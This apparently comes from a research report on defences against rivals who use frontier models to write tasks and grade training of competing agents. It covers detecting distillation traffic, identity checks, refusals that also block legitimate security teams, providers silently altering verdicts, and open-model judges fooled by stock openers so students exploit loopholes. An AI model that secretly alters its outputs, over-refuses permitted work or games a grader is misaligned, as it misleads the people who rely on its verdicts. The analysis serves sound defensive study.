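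No published experiment seems to have tested a provider that alters its verdicts to harm a student. The evidence comes from accidental mistakes and from errors that researchers added to their own verifiers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and none examines how faulty verdicts affect the training of agents on long tasks. It is unknown how a refund agent would respond to such verdicts or how soon its developer would notice.

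### Watching who is asking

A provider that wants to alter only the verdicts it gives a competitor first has to identify that competitor. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes giving unauthorised users edited reasoning and everyone else the original, so it calls for monitoring queries and access. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a single distillation request looks just like a legitimate one, so detection has to rely on patterns across many requests.

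Grading produces a strong pattern in the requests. A training run like Wang and colleagues' needs about a thousand verdicts at every step, all under the same grading instructions. The requests would come in bursts, with pauses while the student's weights change, and the student's attempts would improve from one burst to the next. Anthropic lists similar signs of a campaign: very large volumes in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content that is valuable for training a model. It says it has built classifiers to detect such traffic and tools that find coordinated accounts. The agencies add other signs, such as round-the-clock use without human variation and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum usage.

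Writing tasks is harder to detect, because it takes few requests and can end before training starts. A developer who reuses a public task set makes no requests for tasks. User simulation produces a lot of traffic, but much of it looks like traffic from a company testing its own customer-service agent.

Javaheri and colleagues believe that providers mostly detect campaigns after they have ended, although Anthropic says it found MiniMax's while it was still running. Late detection doesn't help against tasks that the developer has already downloaded. It still has some value against grading, because a developer who loses the grader halfway through a run has to switch to one that scores differently, unless they have already trained a local reward model to reproduce the first grader's verdicts. Javaheri and colleagues consider real-time detection across many requests the most promising direction,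 and they list the use of a closed model as a reward model among the problems it could address.

Detection errors harm honest customers. Suppose 1,000 customers send large volumes of grading requests and ten of them are training competing models. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others flags about 29 customers, of whom 20 are innocent. Customers can complain if the provider blocks them, but if it silently alters their verdicts, a hospital using those verdicts to test its advice service might release a faulty version. The agencies' exception for safety researchers and evaluators would not cover the hospital.

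Identity checks rely less on guesswork, but they take time and exclude people. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says were the most common routes for fraudulent accounts. These customers also have the least time and money for paperwork. Toner describes a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

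### Refusing dangerous work

Refusals can work whether or not the frontier model's outputs enter the student's loss. The student gets no task if the model refuses to write one about breaking into a hospital's network, and no reward if the model refuses to grade a working attack. The provider doesn't need to know who the customer is, because the request itself is dangerous. Javaheri and colleagues consider such defences sensible for particular subjects. They cite Anthropic's report that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which block cybersecurity questions, stopped a rival that wanted to use the model to improve its own cyber skills.

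Refusals stop only requests that look dangerous. In OpenAI's experiment, permitted work was enough to pass on attack skills. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu had Claude grade solutions to hacking puzzles, which suggests that requests that look dangerous also sometimes get through.

Refusals also block people who do similar work for good reasons, such as a security team that wants to grade tests of its own systems. The team can at least see a refusal and go elsewhere, whereas it could not see that the provider had changed a verdict without telling it.

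### If open models can do the same work

These defences all depend on the developer needing the provider's model. Lyu and colleagues filled every helper role with open models, so a developer who loses access to a closed model for customer-service training can probably switch to open ones without much difficulty. The provider's honest customers would still face the checks and occasional false alarms.

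Losing access to frontier models could do more harm in grading. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which meaningless symbols and stock openers fooled GPT-4o 14.6 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o1 6.0 per cent of the time, but fooled a 72B Qwen model 66.8 per cent of the time and a 70B Llama model 80.6 per cent. A student trained with such an open grader is more likely to find a loophole. Developers can fix part of this weakness themselves. In one experiment, further training of an open judge on known loopholes prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it, although newly discovered loopholes still fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

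Closed models also build whole environments with fewer faults than open ones, so cutting off a developer's access to them would probably slow that work too. The delay would last only until an open model was good enough. The developer could run that model on its own machines, where no provider could alter its verdicts, watch the traffic or close the account.
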